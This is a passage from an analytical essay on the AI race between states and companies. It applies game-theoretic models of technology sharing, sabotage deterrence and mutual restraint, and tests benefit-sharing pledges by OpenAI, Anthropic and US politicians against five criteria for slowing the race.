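A leader could try to avoid the problem by compensating its rival during the race instead of afterwards. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines this idea in a model of two states that advance one discovery at a time. Neither knows which discovery will give its owner a lasting advantage. In each period, a state can do research or hold back, and research sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states.

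Suppose the leader pays the laggard every year to stay out of the race but continues its own research, so its lead grows. Suppose also that a laggard five discoveries behind would give up even without a payment. Once the gap reaches five, the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard four behind knows that the next discovery will end its income, so it does better to start racing again while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this and has no reason to pay at a gap of four, which gives the laggard a reason to leave at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, back to the first payment, so the two sides never make a deal.

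A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing, and no court will make it pay the money back.

Yearly payments do work in some versions of the model, because the laggard may expect them to last a long time. If the leader has a 50% chance each year of making its next discovery, a laggard one step from the cut-off can expect about two more years of income. If the chance is 5%, it can expect about twenty, which may be worth more than a small chance of winning. Cases where payments fail but sharing technology would succeed are most likely when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is still far away. Discoveries in AI come quickly, but nobody knows how far away such a breakthrough is.

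### Sharing technology during the race

In Stafford and Trager's alternative, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research of its own. This keeps the gap between them the same. If either side breaks the terms, both race from then on. The laggard never falls hopelessly behind, so its threat to resume racing remains believable and the leader always has a reason to keep sharing.

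Both sides gain something. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard receives a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader tries out new technology and the laggard receives only what the leader has already tested.

Whether rival states agree depends on the gap. In one numerical example, research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, after which the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4 in every later period.

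| Laggard's distance behind | Laggard's choice | Leader's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Race | Share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Accept the deal | Share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Accept the deal | Keep everything | Race |

A laggard one step behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three steps behind, the leader feels too safe to make a deal. The laggard then has a reason to catch up before it negotiates, even though the deal is meant to slow the race.

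Whether rivals race or reach a deal also depends on how much ordinary AI advances are worth. If these advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing, with or without a deal. If they are worth more, as in the table, a deal may require a gap between the rivals that is neither too small nor too large. If they are very valuable, both sides race whatever the gap, so a deal may become harder to reach as AI becomes more profitable.

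Higher stakes can make a deal possible, however, because the leader shares only when it is afraid of losing. In this example, if losing the race lowered the loser's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, no gap would allow a deal. In the earlier models, by contrast, a smaller prize gap makes a race safer. A believable promise to compensate the loser could even weaken a technology-sharing deal by making the leader less afraid.

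The deal also does not cover the most dangerous step, the final discovery, which the leader keeps for itself. The model includes no risk from the breakthrough system. A leader without a competitor would probably feel less pressure to skip safety work, as Stafford and Trager suggest, but their model leaves out that choice.

### When one side cannot check

A technology-sharing deal would be of little use if it required perfect inspections, so Stafford and Trager test two cases in which one side cannot monitor the other at all.

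In the first, the laggard can do research in secret, but it has to hide its discoveries until it is ready to race openly, and an accident would expose it. For some parameter values, the laggard gains from cheating this way, so the leader, expecting it, refuses to share. But if the breakthrough is far off, or accidents are likely or damaging, the laggard does better to save the cost of research and wait for the leader's technology.

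In the second case the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This arrangement can work, but bad luck can end it. Suppose the leader starts two discoveries ahead, has a 40% chance of a discovery each year and must share one every three years. If it discovers nothing for nine years, which has a 1% chance, it will have nothing to share when the third transfer is due. The laggard cannot tell this from cheating, so the two start to race.

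Real inspectors would probably see more than this, since a secret programme large enough to overtake the leader would have to hire many people and buy a lot of equipment. Deciding what counts as one discovery is a harder practical problem. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could instead release all its research up to a certain date.

### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is the main historical precedent. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it. The superpowers then added a promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968.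 States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager think the promise of civilian technology was an important reason why countries such as Egypt and Ukraine gave up the option. Some states also received security guarantees or relied on a nuclear-armed ally. But states can break their promises, as Russia did when it seized Crimea twenty years after undertaking in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders.

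Historians disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a trade. Dane Swango, whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced the bomb, and that it shared technology with some states outside the treaty. But Swango also records that non-nuclear states refused to join unless they got something in return. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers began to help only states that belonged to a non-proliferation agreement. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that this persuaded some states to join.

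The strongest evidence against the bargain, reported by Stafford and Trager, is a finding by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann and others that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Fuhrmann also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. These findings could both be right, since a reactor programme trains people who could later work on a bomb, while inspections and the fear of losing assistance discourage a government from using them that way. But neither finding comes from an experiment. Governments that wanted a bomb may have asked for reactors for that reason, and those that didn't may have been more willing to sign the treaty.

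The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker precedent for a race between two leaders. It restrained latecomers, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads for most of the Cold War. A 1991 treaty eventually limited each to about 6,000 deployed weapons. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence that the United States and China could keep other countries out of an AI race than that they could restrain each other.

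### What a leader could share now

Current proposals include sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) consider all three and suggest that leading states could offer them on condition that recipients follow common safety standards.

A state promised a share of future profits has to trust its rival to pay after the race. The rival could instead provide chips and models during the race, but it would then have to trust the recipient not to use them to compete.

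| What the leader shares | Can the leader take it back? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No | The recipient spends it on racing |
| Use of a model on the leader's servers | Yes, at once | The leader cuts off a country that has come to depend on it |
| A model that anyone can download | No | People misuse it or build on it |
| Chips | Only with built-in controls, which still need much research | The recipient trains a rival system |

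If the leader can withdraw a benefit, the recipient has a reason to keep its side of the deal, but the leader can also use the threat of withdrawal as blackmail. Making the benefit permanent would reassure the recipient more, but would let it break the deal and keep the benefit. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing AI technology could bring a laggard close enough to win, tempting it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Similarly, in the first row of Stafford and Trager's example, the laggard is too close to the leader to accept a deal.

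The record of foreign aid gives recipients little reason to rely on promises of money. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income, but only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that target in 2023. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and AI applications for development, which carry little risk. These are worthwhile for poorer countries but would hardly affect a race mainly between the United States and China.

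Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the windfall clause, has proposed a bargain with stronger conditions. Under the plan in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and deny countries that refused to join both dangerous systems and the chips to build them. Members that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and software. The plan therefore combines a share of the gains with a deterrent set in advance, and both would operate during the race.

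Suppose membership is worth $20 billion a year to a country and expulsion would last ten years. If the other members have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the threat of expulsion deters only violations worth less than $100 billion. This threat might stop a country from hosting a careless developer, but it would not stop a country that expected to dominate the world.

The threat also depends on control of the chip supply. In 2024 the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the supply chain's value, but China was trying to build an independent one. O'Keefe accepts that states may regulate their own military projects less strictly than private companies. He also wants the shared benefits to be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". Judging by the table, that looks hard to achieve. Supervised access to a model comes closest,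 but a recipient would still have to trust the leader not to switch it off.

### The threat of sabotage

A state that distrusts its rival's promises could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend a version of this idea that Hendrycks had published earlier that year with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argue that any superpower would try to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Each would threaten to sabotage a project that endangered its survival, and each would hold back from such projects because it expected the other to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

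Attacks on a rival's AI projects could start with hacking or with corrupting a model during training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how they might escalate to destroying data centres or chip factories. In the best case nobody attacks, because each government avoids provocative projects at home.

This approach avoids the leader's commitment problem, since the laggard acts while it still can and doesn't depend on the leader's later generosity. But the threat has to be reliable. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100, and a state whose bid fails suffers a loss of L. If the rival has a chance r of noticing the bid and stopping it in time, the threat deters the bid only when

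L > 100 × (1 − r) / r.

| Chance that the rival stops the bid in time | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 80% | 25 |
| 40% | 150 |
| 20% | 400 |

Poor detection pushes states towards more violent threats. A rival that can almost always stop the project needs to do little further damage, but one that would probably fail to detect it has to threaten something much worse than the loss of a data centre.

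*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that detection is the weak point of deterrence, because states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than supporters of deterrence admit. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it cannot show what the computers are training or whether researchers have found a much more efficient method. A state might therefore miss the real project or attack a harmless one.

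Escalation is the other main objection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance, but they point out that states have a reason to start a preventive war if they believe it would. The danger is greatest when the leader cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate its rival. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for racing also imply a higher risk of war between great powers. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a rival has a strong reason to stop the leader by force.

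Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that states will feel this temptation whether or not anyone recommends deterrence, so making the threats predictable is better. The plan's supporters want governments to say in advance how they would respond, to build data centres far from cities, and to let rivals see more of what happens inside them. These measures would make accidental war less likely. However, they require some of the cooperation that rivals lack, and sabotage is attractive because they lack it.

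The threat of sabotage may restrain development, but it is also a poor incentive for safety. A developer that passes its safety tests gets its bond back, but a state that fears domination would want to wreck its rival's system even if that system were perfectly safe.

### When danger itself restrains states

States might also hold back without payments or threats if they thought racing was dangerous enough. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. Mutual care is an equilibrium when

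c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The right side is a country's gain from accelerating against a careful rival, before counting the risk. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, that gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the cost is below that gain and when it is above it.

| This country / its rival | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful / careful | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates / careful | 74 | 44 |
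| Careful / accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Accelerates / accelerates | 50 | 20 |

When the cost is 10, each country does best to accelerate whatever the other does. When it is 40, a country does best to be careful if its rival is careful. But if its rival accelerates, accelerating too is still better by 24, because both countries bear the cost either way. Greater danger can therefore make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, so Abraham and colleagues stress the need for ways to verify what the other side is doing.

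The same formula shows how sharing and penalties would help. If the winner gave 20 to the loser, the prizes would be 80 and 40, and mutual care would require a cost above 12 instead of 24. Mutual acceleration would still be an equilibrium, as it would be after any transfer that left the winner better off than the loser. A guaranteed penalty of more than 24 on each country that accelerated would remove that equilibrium. With the transfer in place, a penalty above 12 would be enough. Either penalty would require someone able to impose it on states.

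Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, countries can sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently after a violation, provided that they benefit more from mutual care than from mutual acceleration in the meantime. The threat weakens as AGI approaches because fewer rounds remain for punishment. An agreement would therefore be easier to reach early, before the danger looked urgent.

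Roussel and colleagues let one state start ahead of the other. Each can pause to make its system completely safe, or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. They identify four outcomes:

- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** both will pause or both will race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.

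The next table shows new calculations from their formulas. It assumes that the loser of a safe race gets nothing and that luck has only a modest effect on who wins. Each entry is the loss from a catastrophe divided by the value of winning safely.

| Outcome | Equal rivals | Leader has a 73% chance of winning | Leader has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 2.8 | Below 1.4 |
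| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never |
| Subversion | Never | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 4.3 | Above 3.6 |

Equal rivals may either pause or race if they think a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning would be good. If one state leads, with an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it would pause on its own at that level of danger, and the laggard would pause too. If they think a catastrophe would be only twice as bad as winning would be good, however, the laggard would take advantage of the leader's caution.

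Sharing also makes a pause easier here. If losing the race safely were worth half as much as winning it, equal rivals could both pause once the loss exceeded 0.3, rather than 1.6, and would certainly pause once it exceeded 3.9, rather than 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, and cite warnings from experts, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government thinks losing control would be bad enough to justify stopping. The model also allows a state that pauses to win later with a perfectly safe system. It therefore describes a slow and careful race better than a ban, under which nobody would win.

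This assumption also explains why danger matters here but cancels out in Tan's model, where waiting only lets the rival deploy an equally dangerous system. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses against an equal rival that keeps racing still has an 18% chance of winning safely, so its pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%. If the rival pauses too, the risk falls to zero. Because pausing alone reduces the risk so little, equal rivals will pause regardless of what the other does only if they fear a loss of at least 8.9. Proof that the rival had already paused would lower that figure to 1.6.

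## Would the pledges and public funds now on offer slow the race?

The bargains between states are still proposals, but companies and politicians in the United States have gone further. By December 2026 they had made several offers to share the gains from AI, mostly for reasons of fairness. The question here is whether any of these offers would also make developers more careful.

### Five tests

The earlier models suggest five tests for any such offer. The risks in the table come from the baseline race between two companies, with half the prize pledged and a donation enmity of 0.2.

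| Test | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Gap: does it narrow the gap between winning and losing for the competitors themselves? | The pledge cuts the risk of disaster from 22.9% to 13.2%, but does nothing if competitors don't value where the money goes |
| Timing: do the terms become fixed before anyone knows the winner? | Once companies know who is ahead, the leader would rather cancel in about 60% of races |
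| Enforcement: could anyone make a powerful winner pay? | An even chance of non-payment halves the value of the promise |
| Coverage: does it bind every serious competitor? | If only one of the two companies signs, the risk falls only to 18.5% |
| Conduct: does payment depend on safe behaviour? | A careless loser otherwise receives as much as a careful one |

Making the payment depend on the loser's conduct matters more than it may seem. In the opening example, paying the loser 40 made mutual care possible but left mutual rushing as an equilibrium. Suppose the winner still gives up 40, but the loser receives the money only if it finished its safety tests, and outsiders receive it otherwise.

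| This laboratory / its rival | Loser always receives 40 | Only a careful loser receives 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests / tests | 50 | 50 |
| Rushes / tests | 48 | 48 |
| Tests / rushes | 32 | 32 |
| Rushes / rushes | 40 | 24 |

With the condition, each laboratory does better by testing, whether or not its rival rushes, so mutual rushing is no longer an equilibrium. The payment is no larger than before. The laboratories don't have to trust each other, but they do need an inspector who can tell whether the loser was careful.

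### The cap that OpenAI removed

No AI company has publicly signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above the cap to go to its non-profit parent. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* describes how the company's restructuring in October 2025 removed the caps. Microsoft could have blocked the change but agreed to it in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion. State attorneys general obtained modest governance protections. The non-profit received ordinary shares, about 26% of the company at the time.

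The two arrangements pay out in very different circumstances. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion and their returns were capped at 100 times that amount, or $1 trillion.

| Final value of the company | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

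The shares are worth more to the non-profit than the cap if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, but less if it wins close to the whole prize, which is the case that matters for a race. In the baseline race, the risk would fall from 22.9% to 3.0% if both companies gave up 90% of the prize, and to 18.2% if they gave up 26%.

These figures make the cap look better than it was. It never applied to OpenAI's rivals, and the money would have gone to OpenAI's own parent, so a losing competitor might have valued it very little. The cap's history also suggests that such pledges are hard to enforce. OpenAI renegotiated the cap during the race, while it still needed investors and they wanted better terms, whereas the commitment problem usually involves a winner refusing to pay.

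### A promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more radical promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building AGI first. *Their principles* quotes the full passage.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts safety only to keep the second company from overtaking it, so a leader that believed OpenAI would step aside could be completely safe. OpenAI would be second in half of all baseline races between two companies, so its promise alone, if rivals believed it, would cut the risk from 22.9% to about 11.5%.

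In the same model, OpenAI can gain by breaking its promise, so a rival might not believe it. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and OpenAI is behind by 0.1. Without the promise, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and OpenAI's expected payoff is 0.1. If the leader trusts the promise and is completely safe, and OpenAI keeps it, OpenAI's expected payoff rises to 0.5 and the leader is better off too. But OpenAI could instead overtake the leader with a safety level just under 0.9, which would raise its expected payoff to nearly 0.9.

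Nobody outside OpenAI can enforce the promise, and OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help. It has not publicly invoked the promise. *Their principles* contrasts the charter with a newer version that emphasises gradual deployment and mentions AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the charter. Even if the promise formally still stands, a rival would be unwise to slow down because of it.

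A third early commitment also appears to have ended, on 27 April 2026, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had long provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. As part of a contract between two companies, this provision should have been easier to enforce than a charter, but the companies could agree to end it without the public's consent.

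### What Anthropic would give away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, puts their combined holding at about 1.69 billion shares, or roughly a tenth of the company. The pledges cover about 8% of Anthropic, which was worth $112 billion at the $83 share price in its November 2026 public offering. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, quotes the prospectus, which calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

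The founders will choose which causes receive their donations, so they may value that money nearly as much as what they keep. If they instead saw it as lost, the pledge would leave them with only a fifth as much personal wealth depending on the race. The founders of other laboratories get nothing from the pledge.

The founders would also keep control of the company, a part of the prize they have not offered to share. They jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A founder stays part of that arrangement by keeping 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the flotation, so they could give away the other 98% and still help decide how fast Anthropic develops AI.

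One counterweight is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the company's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), the trust can elect most of the board, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. For them, the gap in profits between winning and losing is already zero, so sharing the gains could not narrow it further. However, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

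Separately, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a company fund that would start with 5% of the shares. The board may add 2% for every 50% increase in Anthropic's value above a baseline, so the rate rises with the company's success, as in a windfall clause. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the flotation price, which would put the first increase at about $124.50 a share.

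The size of the fund depends on what "every 50%" means. Suppose Anthropic's value rose tenfold. If each step required a 50% rise from the value at the previous step, there would be five steps and the fund could reach 15%. If each step were half of the original value, there would be 18 steps and the fund could reach 41%. The next table shows how those shares would affect the baseline race if both companies made the same commitment and donation enmity were 0.2.

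| Share in the fund | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 22.9% |
| 5% | 22.1% |
| 15% | 20.3% |
| 41% | 15.2% |

Only the first 5% is a commitment, since the board can decline to add the rest. Anthropic also owns the fund outright. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted an outside organisation to have the right to sue a company that failed to pay, and nothing Anthropic has announced creates such a right.

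The fund is still large by the standards of corporate giving. Anthropic says that the fund, its founders' pledge and a scheme that matches employees' donations together dedicate about 20% of its shares to the public good (The New Indian Express, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*). Elon Musk's promise to give every American child one share in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is much smaller. Figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* (2026) imply that he would give away about 1% of his holding.

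None of this giving depends on anyone developing AI carefully. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI). On his reading, the company with the most ambitious plan for sharing its gains is also telling investors that it has to keep up with its rivals.

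### Public funds and government stakes

OpenAI proposed a broader arrangement in its 2026 plan, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". Its public wealth fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). In July, Sam Altman reportedly discussed giving 5% of OpenAI to a government-run fund and suggested that other leading developers do the same (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*, 2026).

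If every American laboratory contributed 5%, the fund would receive the same fraction of the prize whoever won, and no chief executive could steer the money towards a favourite cause. But a fund of that size would reduce the baseline risk by less than one percentage point. The plan may also never happen. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cites a report that Altman privately rejected the idea, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was staying out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has instead suggested taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains.

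President Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed for this. By October, Trump had committed to nothing firmer than "I might". In late November he discussed a government stake in Nvidia, the chipmaker, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reported no plan for one. He had still announced no stake in any of the three developers.

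The Trump administration has bought stakes in other companies, however. Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts deals with 41 companies, 15 of them fully closed. It adds that the White House began making individual deals after realising that a proper sovereign wealth fund would need Congress. Negotiating with companies one at a time is a poor way to restrain a race, because each company could get different terms and the last to negotiate would know more about who was winning.

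Senator Sanders's bill is much more specific. Its 50% levy, paid in shares, would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations. The bill also has rules against moving abroad to avoid the tax. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress.

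In the baseline race, the levy would work like the earlier pledge of half the prize and cut the risk to 13.2%, as long as both companies valued the public's gain fairly highly. If the companies then doubled their shares by issuing new ones to pay for chips, the public's stake would fall from half to a quarter, and the risk would rise to 18.4%. Chinese developers would remain outside the scheme, and they would probably care little about dividends for Americans.

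### Is a share better than a promise?

A public equity stake avoids much of the commitment problem. A company that has promised future profits must decide every year whether to pay, and it becomes more tempted to stop as its power grows. Taking back shares it had already handed over would be harder, because that would alarm its other shareholders too. The public could sell some of the shares before the race ended, so it would not have to rely entirely on the winner.

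The fund's other attraction is its votes. Sanders says the public needs the ability to "slow it down", and half the votes could provide that ability, which dividends cannot. But half the shares might not carry half the votes. At Anthropic, the founders' special share would leave the fund with at most about a quarter of the votes, and the trust would still choose most of the board, unless the law overrode both arrangements.

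Cameron argues that a fund cannot keep its votes and also pay people, because technology companies pay few dividends and selling shares means giving up influence. Sanders's bill forbids sales, so all the cash would have to come from dividends. The fund would start at $7 trillion, and paying out 5% a year would require $350 billion. Shareholders who own the other half of the companies would be due the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

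So Cameron is right that the promised dividend is unrealistic for now. He also objects that forced payments would slow the companies' growth. Slower growth is an advantage to anyone who wants to restrain a race, though the payments would restrain only the companies that had to make them.

The more serious objection is that public ownership might give the government a reason to want faster AI development. Prospect, a British magazine, argues that a government holding hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would be reluctant to regulate the companies, and that Altman may consider a 5% stake a bargain for that protection. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute complains that "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams".

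Prospect's example is Norway, which has a fund of more than $2 trillion and still issues licences to drill for oil in the Arctic. The comparison is imperfect because Norway's fund invests in thousands of companies around the world to make the country less dependent on oil. A fund that could hold only AI shares would make its owners more dependent on AI, giving them even more reason to protect the industry.

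To see when this would matter, suppose the AI companies are worth $14 trillion and the public owns half. Waiting for more safety tests would reduce the companies' value by 1% but cut the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point. The disaster would wipe out the companies and do another $100 trillion of damage to the public.

| What the fund's managers count | Cost of waiting | Expected loss avoided | Their vote |
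|---|---|---|---|
| Only the value of the fund | $70 billion | $35 billion | Release |
| Harm to the public as well | $70 billion | $535 billion | Wait |

Private shareholders would vote like the managers in the first row. Public ownership can correct that mistake only if its managers are told to count harm that share prices don't reflect, and are willing to do so. It seems optimistic to expect that of a board of presidential appointees. Voters would notice losing a $1,000 dividend, but not that a disaster had been avoided. A president whose priority was beating China might use the votes to speed up development.

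The American government already has an interest of this kind. Under a January 2026 rule, the Treasury receives an estimated 15% to 20% of the proceeds from some AI chip sales to China. A stake in Nvidia would make the government more tempted to approve such sales, even though chip controls are one of the few ways to slow a rival state.

### Spreading ownership and capability early

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue that society should spread the ownership of AI and the ability to use it while the technology is developing, rather than wait for a windfall. Like O'Keefe and colleagues, they worry that a company large enough to trigger the windfall clause might ignore it. Governments might also nationalise the company first or break it up, as the United States did with the Bell telephone monopoly.

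They understate what the clause would collect when they write that a company earning 10% of world output would give away about 1.81% of its profits. The 1.81% is a share of world output, which is about 18.1% of the company's profits. The error doesn't affect their main point, because a clause can't help anyone who has lost their political influence before it starts to pay.

Huang and Manning's proposals would affect a race in different ways. Wider share ownership, if it came early enough, would settle part of the division of gains before anyone knew the winner. Better internet access, tools for workers and models that work in more languages would help people use AI without making them competitors. But they also suggest pooling computing power and supporting open-source development, which could help new developers reach the frontier and so make the race more dangerous. That risk is a reason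 to be more careful about sharing the means to build the most advanced systems, but not to keep poorer countries from using AI.

### Rivals that own parts of each other

Some AI companies already stand to gain from a competitor's success because they own part of it. After Anthropic's flotation, Amazon was due to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the flotation price, those stakes were worth roughly $158 billion and $149 billion. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its loans into shares. Both companies also build their own AI models, as does Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

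Google would therefore lose less if Anthropic won, but the effect is small. Suppose the two laboratories in the opening example are Google and Anthropic, and Anthropic tests. If Google tests too, it expects half of 100 plus half of 13.7, or about 57. If it rushes, it expects 80. Google would need to own more than 60% of Anthropic for testing to be the better choice.

Smaller stakes would be enough if the laboratories owned shares in each other. If each owned 37.5% of the other, a laboratory facing a careful rival would expect a payoff of 50 whether it took care or rushed, so any larger stake would make care the better choice. But Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google, and competition authorities would have good reason to object if the leading laboratories bought more than a third of each other.

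An ordinary investor who owned equal parts of every laboratory would have no prize gap, because they would get the same prize whoever won. They would want every laboratory to be careful. But such investors have little say. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and the founders' special share outvotes everyone else on most matters.

The large investors also have an opposing interest. Anthropic has committed about $901 billion to long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and its suppliers include Amazon, Google's parent company, Microsoft and SpaceX. These companies earn money from Anthropic's spending whether or not it wins the race, so they are hurt less if it loses. They also earn more the faster it expands.

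The final table applies the five tests to each arrangement as it stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Narrows the gap? | Fixed in advance? | Enforceable? | Covers all serious competitors? | Depends on safe conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's former profit cap | Potentially a lot, for a very large prize | It was, until 2025 | Weakly: OpenAI renegotiated it | No | No |
| OpenAI's charter promise | No, but it would remove a competitor | On paper | No | No | Yes, the leader's |
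| Anthropic founders' pledge | Hardly | No: amounts and recipients undecided | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | Slightly | The first 5% only | Weakly: Anthropic owns the fund | No | No |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund, at 5% | Slightly | If companies join soon | Fairly well, after the transfer | Only American ones, if all join | No |
| Sanders's 50% levy | Moderately, if rivals value the public's gain | If it passes soon | Fairly well | Not Chinese developers | No, but votes might block a release |
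| Trump's proposed stakes | Unknown | No terms yet | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of it |
| Holdings between rivals | Slightly, for the investor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
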